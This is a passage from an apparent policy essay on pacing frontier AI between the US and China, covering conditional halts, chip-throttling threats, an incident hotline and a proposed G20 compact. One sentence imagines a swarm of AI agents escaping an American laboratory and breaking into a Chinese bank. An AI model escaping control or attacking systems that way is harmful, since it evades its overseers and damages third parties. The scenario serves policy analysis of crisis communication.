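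*Plan A* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, says that in practice it may be good to start with domestic regulation. That seems right, because a government that has never inspected one of its own laboratories has little idea what to ask of a foreign one, and enforcing domestic rules would train the inspectors an international agreement would need. The danger is that the rules slow American companies for years and no agreement follows.

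### Offers and threats

A conditional halt might solve the problem of who goes first. Kennedy's 1963 promise on atmospheric nuclear tests was conditional in this way. An American president could announce that the country's companies would start no larger training runs for three months, and would continue to hold off only if China did the same and admitted inspectors. If China refused, the United States would have given up at most three months of a seven-month lead. The three-month halt would add little safety directly, but China's response would show whether Beijing is serious when it talks about the danger.

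In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to give up throttling in exchange for pacing. The most obvious tools for throttling are chip controls, limits on renting compute abroad and a crackdown on distillation.

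Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value racing on at 5, because they may catch up, and a deal that keeps them second at 4. They refuse the deal. If they expect Washington to throttle them unless they sign, and this cuts the value of racing to 3, they should accept. But if they expect to be throttled even after signing, and this cuts the value of the deal to 2, they should refuse again. The threat therefore works only if they believe that Washington won't throttle them once they sign.

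Amodei's plan is weak on this point, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whether or not Beijing agrees, they give it no reason to agree. Washington has also already carried out part of the threat. The November rule on remote access took effect without any offer to withdraw it, so it is now useful in negotiations only if the government is willing to repeal it. Someone who thinks a narrow lead is dangerous will not want to do that. An American president could instead make the deal more attractive by promising to share the benefits of AI, but that would also reduce the advantage of being ahead.

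Threats can also speed up the race. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan had perhaps two years' supply, and its leaders decided to fight before it ran out. Chips are not used up like oil, and China is very unlikely to go to war over a licensing rule. But a threat to cut off chips in effect gives Chinese leaders a deadline, and with it a strong reason to buy, smuggle and build as many chips as they can beforehand and to train their largest models early.

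They may also take it as proof that American concern about safety was always about containing China, which several experts in Qi's article already believe. The threat is least likely to backfire if Washington makes it privately, with a specific deal attached, before the controls are in place. Washington has mostly done the opposite. Throttling can begin within months, and in the short run it protects or even extends the American lead. Without a deal, though, it doesn't make American models, which are the most capable, any less dangerous.

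### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. Before the meeting, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the problem. The two governments still agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

The hotline might prevent a dangerous mistake by letting the two governments talk during a crisis. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them. But the hotline would not slow AI development, and it might not lead to a broader agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban treaty less than two months later, but they had already been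 discussing the treaty for years.

Trump quickly ruled out anything more. On 26 September he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, because America was leading by a lot (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026, a ChinaTechNews.com copy of an Al Jazeera story). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

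His reasoning supports keeping American technology secret, but it doesn't support refusing to discuss limits. The leading country has the most to offer in a negotiation, and an agreement that froze both sides would keep it ahead. If the United States waits until China has caught up, it will have to bargain as an equal. Trump's confidence is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's warning that even a moratorium at home would lose the race, because a lead as large as Trump says could survive a short moratorium.

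Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20 group of the largest economies. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI is built for good purposes and kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

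None of the guardrails limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so the compact would have almost no effect on the American lead. The guardrail about stepping in could restrict development if governments decided that fully automated AI research breaks it, but they have not said so. G20 statements are not legally binding, and leaders usually sign them at a summit towards the end of the year. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. China may be willing, but Trump has already rejected any global scheme to control AI.

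Officials could do useful work without committing anyone to a halt. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Engineers from both countries could test a chip-monitoring device in one data centre each without agreeing on what it would later enforce. Garekar (2026) suggests in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the two countries' leaders might not cooperate until an accident changes their minds. If that happened, the slowest part of the work would already be under way.

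### What could be in force by the end of 2027

Outside evaluators are already working at Anthropic, and other companies could admit them within weeks. Waiting periods could spread as quickly, because each company can adopt one on its own without breaking antitrust law. A federal law that could block training is much less likely within the year, since the Democrats might have to override a veto. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

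A verified halt could not be in force by then, even if both presidents wanted one, because nobody has yet trained the inspectors or located the chips. An unverified halt could start within weeks, as the 1958 nuclear test moratorium did. For AI, three to six months is about the longest halt on the largest training runs that either side could sensibly accept on trust, because a side that cheated could not gain much more time than that.

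Someone who thinks evaluators and waiting periods are enough for the next year therefore faces no conflict between the two arguments. The arguments do conflict for people such as Scher and colleagues, who think only a halt is enough, because the mutual halt they want will almost certainly not exist by the end of 2027. But even they have an option between a permanent American halt and continuing at full speed. A conditional halt shorter than the American lead over China would keep the United States ahead while its diplomats found out whether China would join.
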